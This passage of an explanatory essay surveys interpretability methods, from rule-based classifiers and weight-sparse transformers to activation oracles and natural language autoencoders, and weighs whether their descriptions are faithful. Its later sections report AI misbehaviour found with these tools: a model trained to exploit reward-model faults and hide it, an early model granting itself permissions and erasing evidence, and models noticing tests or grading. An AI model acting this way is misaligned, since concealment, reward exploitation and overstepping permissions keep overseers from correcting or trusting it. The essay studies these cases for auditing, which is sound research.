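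They tried this on a well-known breast cancer dataset with nine measurements per case. Software searched for the most useful pairs of measurements and for rectangles in which one class was common. It found a rule that uses only four measurements. The rule assigns a case to the first class if its eighth and ninth measurements fall inside one rectangle and its sixth and seventh fall outside two others. Each rectangle is a pair of ranges, so a doctor who knows the measurements can apply the rule by hand. The rule classified 93.60% of cases correctly.

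In a second version, each measurement is a stick whose length is the measurement's value and whose angle depends on its weight. The sticks are joined end to end. A stick of length 4 with a weight of 0.5 is drawn at 60 degrees and reaches 2 units to the right, so the horizontal position of the last tip is a weighted sum. The drawing shows a linear model, which Kovalerchuk and colleagues regard as only quasi-explained until someone turns it into rules. They also drew each case this way as a separate image and trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, on the images, with 97.22% accuracy.

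The two figures are not comparable. The 93.60% covers all the data, including the cases the software used to find the rule, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule would work on new patients. The 97.22% comes from ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the cases into ten parts, trains on nine of them, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Kovalerchuk and colleagues have doubts about cross-validation, because the training sets overlap and are only a few of the many possible ones, but it at least tests a model on cases it hasn't seen.

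The more accurate result also depends on a black box. A doctor can recover a patient's values from the drawing, but she can't see why the convolutional network classified it as malignant. She would still need an explanation, such as a heatmap of the drawing.

Later work does not use the network. In *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates*, Kovalerchuk and Phan (2021) found 13 rules that correctly classify all 683 cases in the collection. Again, they built the rules from these same cases, and one rule covers a single patient. In *Full high-dimensional intelligible learning in 2-D lossless visualization space* (2023), they treat rules that cover fewer than 17 cases as probably too specific, and either merge them with larger rules or make no prediction.

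The 13 rules are also harder to read than they look. In these drawings, the horizontal position is a running total of several measurements. The largest rule, which covers 382 benign cases, applies if this total is between 15 and 20.5 at a point where the vertical measurement is between 1 and 1.5. All nine measurements are grades from 1 to 10, so adding them makes more sense than adding quantities with different units, such as blood pressure and temperature. But a pathologist would still have to ask what the total means, and Kovalerchuk's group asks the same question about linear models.

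Most of these tests use small tables of data. Huber and colleagues, for example, used data on irises, wheat seeds, radar readings and the same breast cancer cases. Rudin's advice is easy to follow for such data, and a hospital or bank with a few dozen meaningful columns should at least try a glass-box model before using a network and an explainer. But none of these methods produces a model that can hold a conversation.

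### Language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make language models themselves easier to understand. In an ordinary model, nearly every neuron connects to a great many others. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), calls this "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The researchers removed most of the connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step, and they kept fewer weights as training went on. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

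They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

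In one task, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. This explanation describes the network's own parts and doesn't use a surrogate model.

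An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something that nobody has looked for. Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Two brackets among 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but among 100 they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

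As a whole, these models are still far from transparent. The researchers worked out only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead, and counted a weight as interpretable only if it passed two complementary checks. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed both, which was not true of ordinary models. This is an improvement, but some of the nonzero weights in sparse models remain unexplained.

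For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A year later, in November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports the same limit and adds that training sparse models takes substantially more computing power than usual.

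Other designs may be more efficient. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at a time instead of how many connections exist. In its experiments, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 did not make predictions worse as long as the layers became about 2.3 times wider. However, the model was small, and its results were in the range of earlier models that write simple stories. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on scale studies whether an explainer improves as it grows while its target stays fixed and opaque, not whether a model becomes easier to understand as its own training grows.

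Because sparse models may never catch up with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. To align the two models, training also runs hybrids, in which the computation crosses from one model to the other partway through, and penalizes any resulting change in the ordinary model's output. The early results are promising, but the sparse model is again a surrogate, and a circuit found in it remains a hypothesis about the ordinary model until someone tests it by changing the corresponding state there.

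## Language models that describe another model's internal states

A verbalizer is a language model that takes in an activation from the target model and writes a few English sentences about it, whereas the bridges between a sparse model and an ordinary one translate activations into other activations that someone still has to interpret. In the best-known versions, the verbalizer starts out as a copy of the target.

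Using a copy of a language model to describe the original's activations is a clear case of explaining one black box with another, because the copy's billions of weights are as unreadable as the original's. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) concede that the verbalizer they built at Anthropic is "fundamentally a black box", and that they can't tell which part of an activation led it to write what it did. Kovalerchuk and colleagues had objected to both the vocabulary of black-box explanations and the method behind them. The verbalizer largely fixes the vocabulary, since it writes in ordinary English, but leaves the method as opaque as before.

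*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that language models trained to explain computations explain their own better than those of a different model. This is a good reason to use a copy of the model being explained. A hospital can't use a copy of its X-ray network this way, because the network doesn't generate text. The language model that wrote "nodule with an irregular border" under a heatmap was imaginary, and the methods below all describe other language models.

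### Labels for 307,200 neurons

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's response to each word, and proposed a label such as "days of the week". Given only the label, GPT-4 then guessed how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of some passages. The label's score was the correlation between these guesses and the neuron's actual responses. If the neuron's responses to four words were 0, 9, 0 and 8, and GPT-4 guessed 0, 10, 1 and 7, the label would score 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

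This method is appealing because it tests labels by their predictions, so a label can't succeed just by sounding right. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting, and people still wrote better labels than GPT-4 did.

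Even high-scoring labels were less accurate than their scores suggested. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 and collected words that fitted each one. On average, a neuron responded to only 64% of the words that fitted its label, and only half of the words it responded to fitted the label. The "days of the week" neuron responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday, and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

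Such labels could score so well because each score came from just ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half the label is wrong, but a random passage rarely contains "2001", so the label would probably get a perfect score.

The scores also cover only what activates a neuron, not how the neuron then affects the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. Huang and colleagues changed the activations of labeled neurons to test whether the model's answers would change as the labels implied, and found little or no effect.

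### Asking questions about an activation

A label describes one neuron, but networks spread much of what they represent over many neurons, so later verbalizers take a whole activation as input. In some early attempts, researchers gave a copy of the model an activation in place of a word and asked it to describe the activation, without training it for this task. The results were unreliable because activations from the middle of a network are quite different from the numbers that represent words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trained the copy to describe activations.

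To create a training example, the researchers might tell the target model to imagine that it is a pirate and then ask what color the sky is. The target answers, "It be blue, matey". A second language model then writes questions and answers about the exchange, such as how the assistant will speak ("like a pirate"). A copy of the target receives the target's activations and one of these questions, and is trained to give the matching answer. The copy could learn to read the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction, so the researchers sometimes gave it only the activations for the question about the sky. These still contain some information about the instruction, because attention layers carry it forward to later words.

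Pan and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer could identify a hidden role. They told the target model to impersonate one of 25 scientists and gave the verbalizer only the activations from the user's side of the conversation. It identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, which could read the whole conversation. The activations held information that was missing from the text, where a reply that hints at codebreaking could fit either Alan Turing or Claude Shannon.

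All the questions and answers came from about 17,000 examples of a few kinds, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalization among the method's difficulties. Karvonen and colleagues broadened the training by adding yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a movie review is positive, and an exercise that needs no written answers, in which the verbalizer predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. They trained their models, which they call activation oracles, on about a million examples.

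An oracle's correct answer does not necessarily show how the target model interpreted its input, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as a reason why such models are hard to evaluate. For example, an oracle that correctly answers that a review is negative may have reconstructed the words "a dreadful film" from the activation and worked out the sentiment itself.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on secrets that do not appear in the text. They took 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method of inspecting activations reached just 4%. On three of four tests of hidden knowledge or behavior, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often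 answers with little basis, because they didn't train it to express uncertainty. They call their approach "black-box interpretability" and accept that users can't follow how an oracle reached its answer.

Oracles also depend on someone asking the right question. An engineer who has no idea why a model misbehaved may not know what to ask, and a question such as "Does the model take the user to be Russian?" already suggests an answer.

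### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is English text. An NLA needs no questions or known answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the system as three copies of one language model.

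The first copy, the target, supplies the activations and never changes. The second, the verbalizer, receives a single activation, inserted into its instructions in place of a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, receives only these passages and has to turn them back into the original activation, a list of numbers. It consists of the target's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a simple final step that produces the numbers. If the passages omit something important about the activation, the reconstruction will usually be worse.

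Training tries to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. To calculate ‖h − ĥ‖², take the difference between each number in h and its counterpart in ĥ, square the differences and add them up. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, which the researchers first scale so that every activation has length 1. Suppose instead that there were only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.3) for the first, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. If it returns (0.3, 0.7) for the second, the squared distance is again 0.18, so the loss is 0.18.

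Whether that is good depends on how much the activations differ from one another in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L/V,

where V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. In the example, the mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation is at a squared distance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 from it. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1.

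FVE measures how well one network can reconstruct activations from text written by another. A false statement on the right subject can also improve the reconstruction, so an FVE of 0.64 doesn't mean that 64% of the text is true.

### Keeping the text readable

The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could lower it just as well by developing a private code. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

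Untrained copies don't work either. The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They give Claude Opus 4.5 passages that break off at a random point and ask it to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that stops partway through the name "Joseon", Claude's first item is that the dynasty's name needs completing. The researchers also record the target's activation where each passage stops. They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

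Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its list is an educated guess about what the target might be representing. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions deliberately steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer thus learns to write plausible descriptions before it is rewarded for informative ones, so plausibility alone is not good evidence that a description is informative.

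The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions of many activations, and the closer the reconstruction is to the original, the higher the reward. Training makes descriptions that earn high rewards more likely. The reconstructor learns at the same time by comparing its output with the correct activation. To keep the text readable, the researchers subtract from the reward a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This discourages the verbalizer's choice of words from drifting too far during training.

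By the end of training, the NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the descriptions probably don't rely much on a hidden code. The writing got steadily worse during training, probably because the researchers didn't reward good writing.

Training and running the verbalizer both take a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The trained verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation it describes. Engineers therefore can't practically describe every activation in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, and have to choose which parts to examine.

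### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. This suggests that the model represented a possible rhyme before it started the second line, as Lindsey and colleagues had found with an older Claude model.

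To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and new descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target's own activation at the line break. If that activation helped to determine the rhyme, the second line should now end differently. With a large enough change, "rabbit" disappeared, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

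As in the Texas experiment, the explainer made the prediction and the target produced the answer. A weakness of the experiment is that adding something related to mice might make a model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. The instructions to the target, Opus 4.6, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and added the resulting difference to the target's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change to the activation had less effect. The edit didn't add any odd numbers to the description, so it can't have worked just by making certain words more likely. However, the result is fragile. Small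 changes to the prompt alter how often the model gives even numbers, and the effect doesn't seem to occur in Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's public interface.

### Replies in Russian and an ignored calculation

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also referred to the language of the reply long before it began, and hardly ever to other foreign languages.

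Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired user messages translated into English with replies left in the original language, which would have taught the model to infer a user's "real" language from slight clues. They searched the training data and found such examples.

I find this the most convincing case study because anyone with access to the data can check it without trusting the verbalizer. The best test of whether the faulty examples caused the replies would be to retrain the model without them, but the examples are a very natural explanation.

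In another case, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 before it used the tool, and relied on that answer rather than the tool's.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which shows which features contribute to an answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool returned its result, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. Attribution graphs have their own faults, but they work so differently from a verbalizer that the two methods are unlikely to produce the same error by chance.

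The descriptions also referred to deception, which would be alarming if the model had planned to mislead the user. But these references appeared only at the reported answer, not before it, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but the researchers had to interpret the descriptions to reach it, even though they were in plain English.

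### Looking for a hidden motive

The auditing test comes closest to the work these tools are meant for. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 faults in reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. One alleged fault was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these faults and conceal that it was doing so.

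An auditor, a language model with investigative tools, had to discover the motive behind the odd behavior. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, even without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that referred to known biases of reward models.

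This is a clear improvement, though the auditors still failed more than five times out of six. When they could search only the training data that contained the invented documents, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help. The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA was for a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from NLAs for a later layer didn't mention reward models.

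The test also shows a drawback of using a copy. The NLA's own training included none of the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of a model that had already learned from them, so it could have contained information about the Oxford study before it received any activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as training that drew out knowledge already in the model. That is enough for an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate has to ask whether the description came from the activation or from information already in the verbalizer.

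### How developers use verbalizers in late 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, because the descriptions often contain made-up details. They give a statement more weight if it also appears in the descriptions of neighboring words. They treat their findings as hypotheses and test them with other methods before fully trusting them. Used this way, a verbalizer is a source of hypotheses, much like the heatmap that led researchers to the copyright tag.

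*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reports that NLAs are common in pre-release audits of models. Its examples come from Anthropic, where Mossing also worked on the original method. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how someone would grade its work, although neither its instructions nor its answers mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Anthropic has also used NLAs to estimate how often a model recognizes that it is being tested. The descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

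Demand for such tools is likely to grow. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can check less of it by reading.

Researchers outside Anthropic can use NLAs too, because the company released several for open models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used them in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* to compare a model with a version that had received further training. They subtracted one model's activation from the other's and gave the verbalizer the difference. For most of the models that were hiding a Taboo word, the description revealed it. They usually didn't have to train a new NLA for the altered model, which matters because training one is expensive. On models trained to give harmful advice, though, the method did worse than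 the best existing ways of finding out what the training had changed.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that NLAs can bring out information that a model holds but doesn't report reliably. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true when it guessed a blogger's age or the period of a book. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a verbalizer would have less to add.

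They then improved the NLAs, mainly by letting the verbalizer read activations from many layers and from earlier words. Training an NLA for longer helped less. Every test score rose at first, but two later fell while the reconstructions kept improving. One of these tests checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a math problem, and the other whether they revealed when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information may help the reconstructor little, so longer training replaces it with details that help more, even if they are less useful to an auditor.

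## Whether those descriptions are true of the model they describe

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation from and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a language model is reading a story about a woman called Maria, and a verbalizer describes one of its activations as "Maria likes pasta, and the model is about to recommend a restaurant". This could go wrong in at least three ways:

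- The verbalizer may have guessed. It associates the name with Italy and Italy with pasta, but the model reading the story doesn't.
- The story may have mentioned pasta a few words earlier. That part of the description is then correct, but anyone who read the story would already know it.
- The model may really be representing pasta at that point, but have no plan to recommend a restaurant.

Researchers can detect guesses and restated text with fairly simple experiments, but false claims about the function of an internal state are much harder to detect.

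### Knowledge that belongs to the verbalizer

When the verbalizer is a copy of the target, both usually encode the same facts, so a correct answer doesn't show which model the information came from. To avoid this problem, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained a small target model on made-up biographies and interviews, then passed its activations to verbalizers that had not been trained on data about these people and asked the verbalizers about them.

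The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time when the invented facts suited the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a target model on the result. Its answers for the shuffled people matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned, so it had evidently been inferring countries from names. In a fantasy version, where the possible answers were also made up, the verbalizer scored zero on all six questions, as did Patchscopes, an older method.

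Li and colleagues also reversed the experiment by training the verbalizer, but not the target, on the fantasy facts. A verbalizer that only translated the target's activations could not have produced these facts. The LatentQA verbalizer got between 12% and 45% of them right, depending on the question. Even its guesses came from a set of made-up answers that only the verbalizer had been trained on.

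These experiments used models with 8 billion weights and did not include NLAs. The scores may also have been zero because the facts were hard for any method to read from the target's activations. In a related test, a simple classifier trained on those activations identified only 18% to 38% of the attributes. Karvonen and colleagues report that activation oracles can recover biographical facts added to a model by further training, even when those facts don't appear in the text. A verbalizer can therefore sometimes report information that only the target contains, but it isn't safe to assume that any given description does so.

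Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, ran into this problem with Qwen3, a Chinese language model that refuses to discuss or gives false answers about topics such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. They asked an oracle what information the model was withholding. But the oracle was a copy of Qwen3 with further training, so it already had that information. According to a longer account of the experiments, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, it sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activation. The extra training had apparently loosened its censorship. Running a verbalizer without an activation is an easy test, and Jakkli and colleagues want it to become standard.

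### Descriptions that repeat the text

An activation oracle that correctly calls a review negative may have only recovered the review's words from the activation. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion, and oracles are prone to it because they are mostly trained to recover nearby text.

Li and colleagues trained one model to rebuild the input text from the target model's activations, then gave only the rebuilt text to an ordinary language model. The language model matched or beat the LatentQA verbalizer on four of six question sets that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers. On questions about a country's currency, for instance, it was right 82% of the time and the verbalizer 79%. High scores on such questions show that the activations preserve the input text, but not that the verbalizer has extracted anything else from them.

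Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed tests in which recovering the text would not help. In one, they gave the target 25 math problems, each in a complete version and a version missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral fragments from its answers, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle activations for the same words after a complete problem and after an incomplete one. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact. In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target wrote it. It repeatedly answered 10 and 12, even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

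The oracle did better when the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly toward talking like a pirate. It detected the change before the target's writing showed any sign of it. Jakkli and colleagues think the limitations look fixable, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from training on questions that an oracle can't answer by recovering the text.

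The best reply to the text-inversion objection comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's released NLAs for four open models, with three altered versions of each model whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The researchers ran the verbalizer on every token in this shared text. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of tokens, and another version's secret word at no more than 2.8%.

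Text inversion can't explain this, because the text was identical for all three versions of the model. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same verbalizer, trained only on the original model, described all three. Only the activations differed, so the word must have come from them.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found further evidence using activations that no text had produced. They added and subtracted activations, as in "king minus man plus woman", where the expected result is "queen". At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The verbalizer may have completed some of these analogies itself, but it can't have been repeating a source text, because there was none.

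So NLA descriptions can contain information that is in the target but not in the transcript. But the word "moon" only shows what an activation is about. The model might be preparing a hint about the moon or suppressing the word, and the description would pass the secret-word test either way.

### Identifying a state and describing its role

Šekrst and Geld argue that the way NLAs learn leaves exactly this question open. Their argument has five steps:

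1. A description is faithful only if the role it gives a state is the role the state really plays in producing the output.
2. An NLA's score depends only on how closely the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the description.
3. To rebuild the activation, the reconstructor has to know which state the description refers to. It doesn't have to know what the state does.
4. A description can therefore identify the right state, give it a false role, and score as well as a true description.
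5. So a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is faithful.

In Šekrst and Geld's example, a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the part about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. Changing the state inside the model would distinguish these descriptions, because they predict different effects on what the model writes. Šekrst and Geld compare the score to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out and still be wrong about what he did that night.

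The third step is the most open to challenge. A state's role may help distinguish it from similar states, so a true description of that role could help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld accept that a clause describing the role can improve the score. They reply that the score improves because the clause moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, not because it is true, and that a false clause with similar wording could improve it as much.

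This shows that a good score doesn't guarantee that a description is true, though it may still be some evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so for these claims the score is weak evidence of truth, though the results were noisy. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this pattern would also appear if reconstruction depended on how close a claim is to the text's subject, since true claims would be the closest. The experiment didn't include claims about the model's own processing, so nobody knows whether true claims of that kind have the same advantage.

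When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "reward" to "penalty", the target's output often changed to match. This looks like evidence against Šekrst and Geld, who answer that each new word pointed the reconstructor to a different state. A word that pointed to the same state but misdescribed it would have scored just as well. The target's behavior after the change showed that the state mattered, but the score doesn't measure that behavior.

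They also doubt that the reward experiment revealed a belief. Adding the difference between the two descriptions may have worked much like adding a line to the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. In that case, the state affects the model's choice, but it could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain answers.

Near the end of their paper, Šekrst and Geld propose a condition for accepting such explanations. There must be a check that could prove the explanation wrong, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to it. They would test a sample of claims about what states do by changing those states and watching the model's output. To make this cheaper, they suggest the following procedure:

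1. Edit the part of the description that gives the state a role, and rebuild the activation from both versions.
2. If the two reconstructions are the same, mark the claim as unverified, because the score doesn't support it.
3. If they differ, add the difference to the target's activation and see whether its behavior changes as the claim implies.

They would also list claims about a state's role separately from the words that identify that state, and publish how often the verbalizer's checkable claims are false.

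The condition is a good one, but the easy procedure is open to the paper's own objection. If an edit can act like a new instruction, the target model may behave as predicted even though the original claim was false. Suppressing the state without adding anything would be a better test. If the state softens bad news, the model should become blunter without it, and an edited sentence could not have caused the change.

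### Invented details

Claims about the input text are much easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of them were false, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

False details can still help the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on the reconstructions, but rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions made the reconstructions substantially worse. For example, three wrong names from the same Korean dynasty can still indicate the right subject, even if they contradict each other.

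Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the text. The text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. For example, one text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description from a similar NLA, for the model Qwen, contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The descriptions were still informative, since another language model could use the description alone to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time.

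"Unsupported" here means that the text neither states nor implies the claim. If a verbalizer correctly reported that a model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before the word appeared, this measure would count the report as unsupported. The figures therefore don't show that 76% to 93% of the claims are false of the model. But the three different real names given for one singer can't be defended this way.

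When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three models, the share of unsupported claims rose as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the share stayed flat, but they used different models and counted only claims that could be checked against the text. False claims did not become rarer in either study, though they should have if better reconstruction required more truthful descriptions.

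Part of the trouble is that the usual reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and it happens to be (1, 0). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out two of the four. But the reconstructor has to return a single activation of length 1. If it returns (1, 0), its squared error is 0 for one of the remaining possibilities and 4 for the other, an average of 2. No other answer has a lower average, and without the description the best possible average is also 2. In general, the lowest average error is

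2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the mean of all the activations that fit the description and ‖μ‖ is its length. Here the mean is (0, 0) with or without the word "horizontal", so training gives the verbalizer no reason to write it.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" shows which one is the original, so the description is rewarded for including it. On three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information while unsupported claims increased less. But Flow-NLA still rewards descriptions for predicting activations, and the researchers acknowledge that it may also reward unsupported wording.

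Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. After the usual training, they ran 50 more rounds in which a language model compared each description with the text and with sampled continuations of it. Correct claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. This made the claims about the text substantially more accurate, while a vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Earlier, they had used a similar reward throughout training, and false claims became rarer mainly because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, given a notice about a Korean-language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting".

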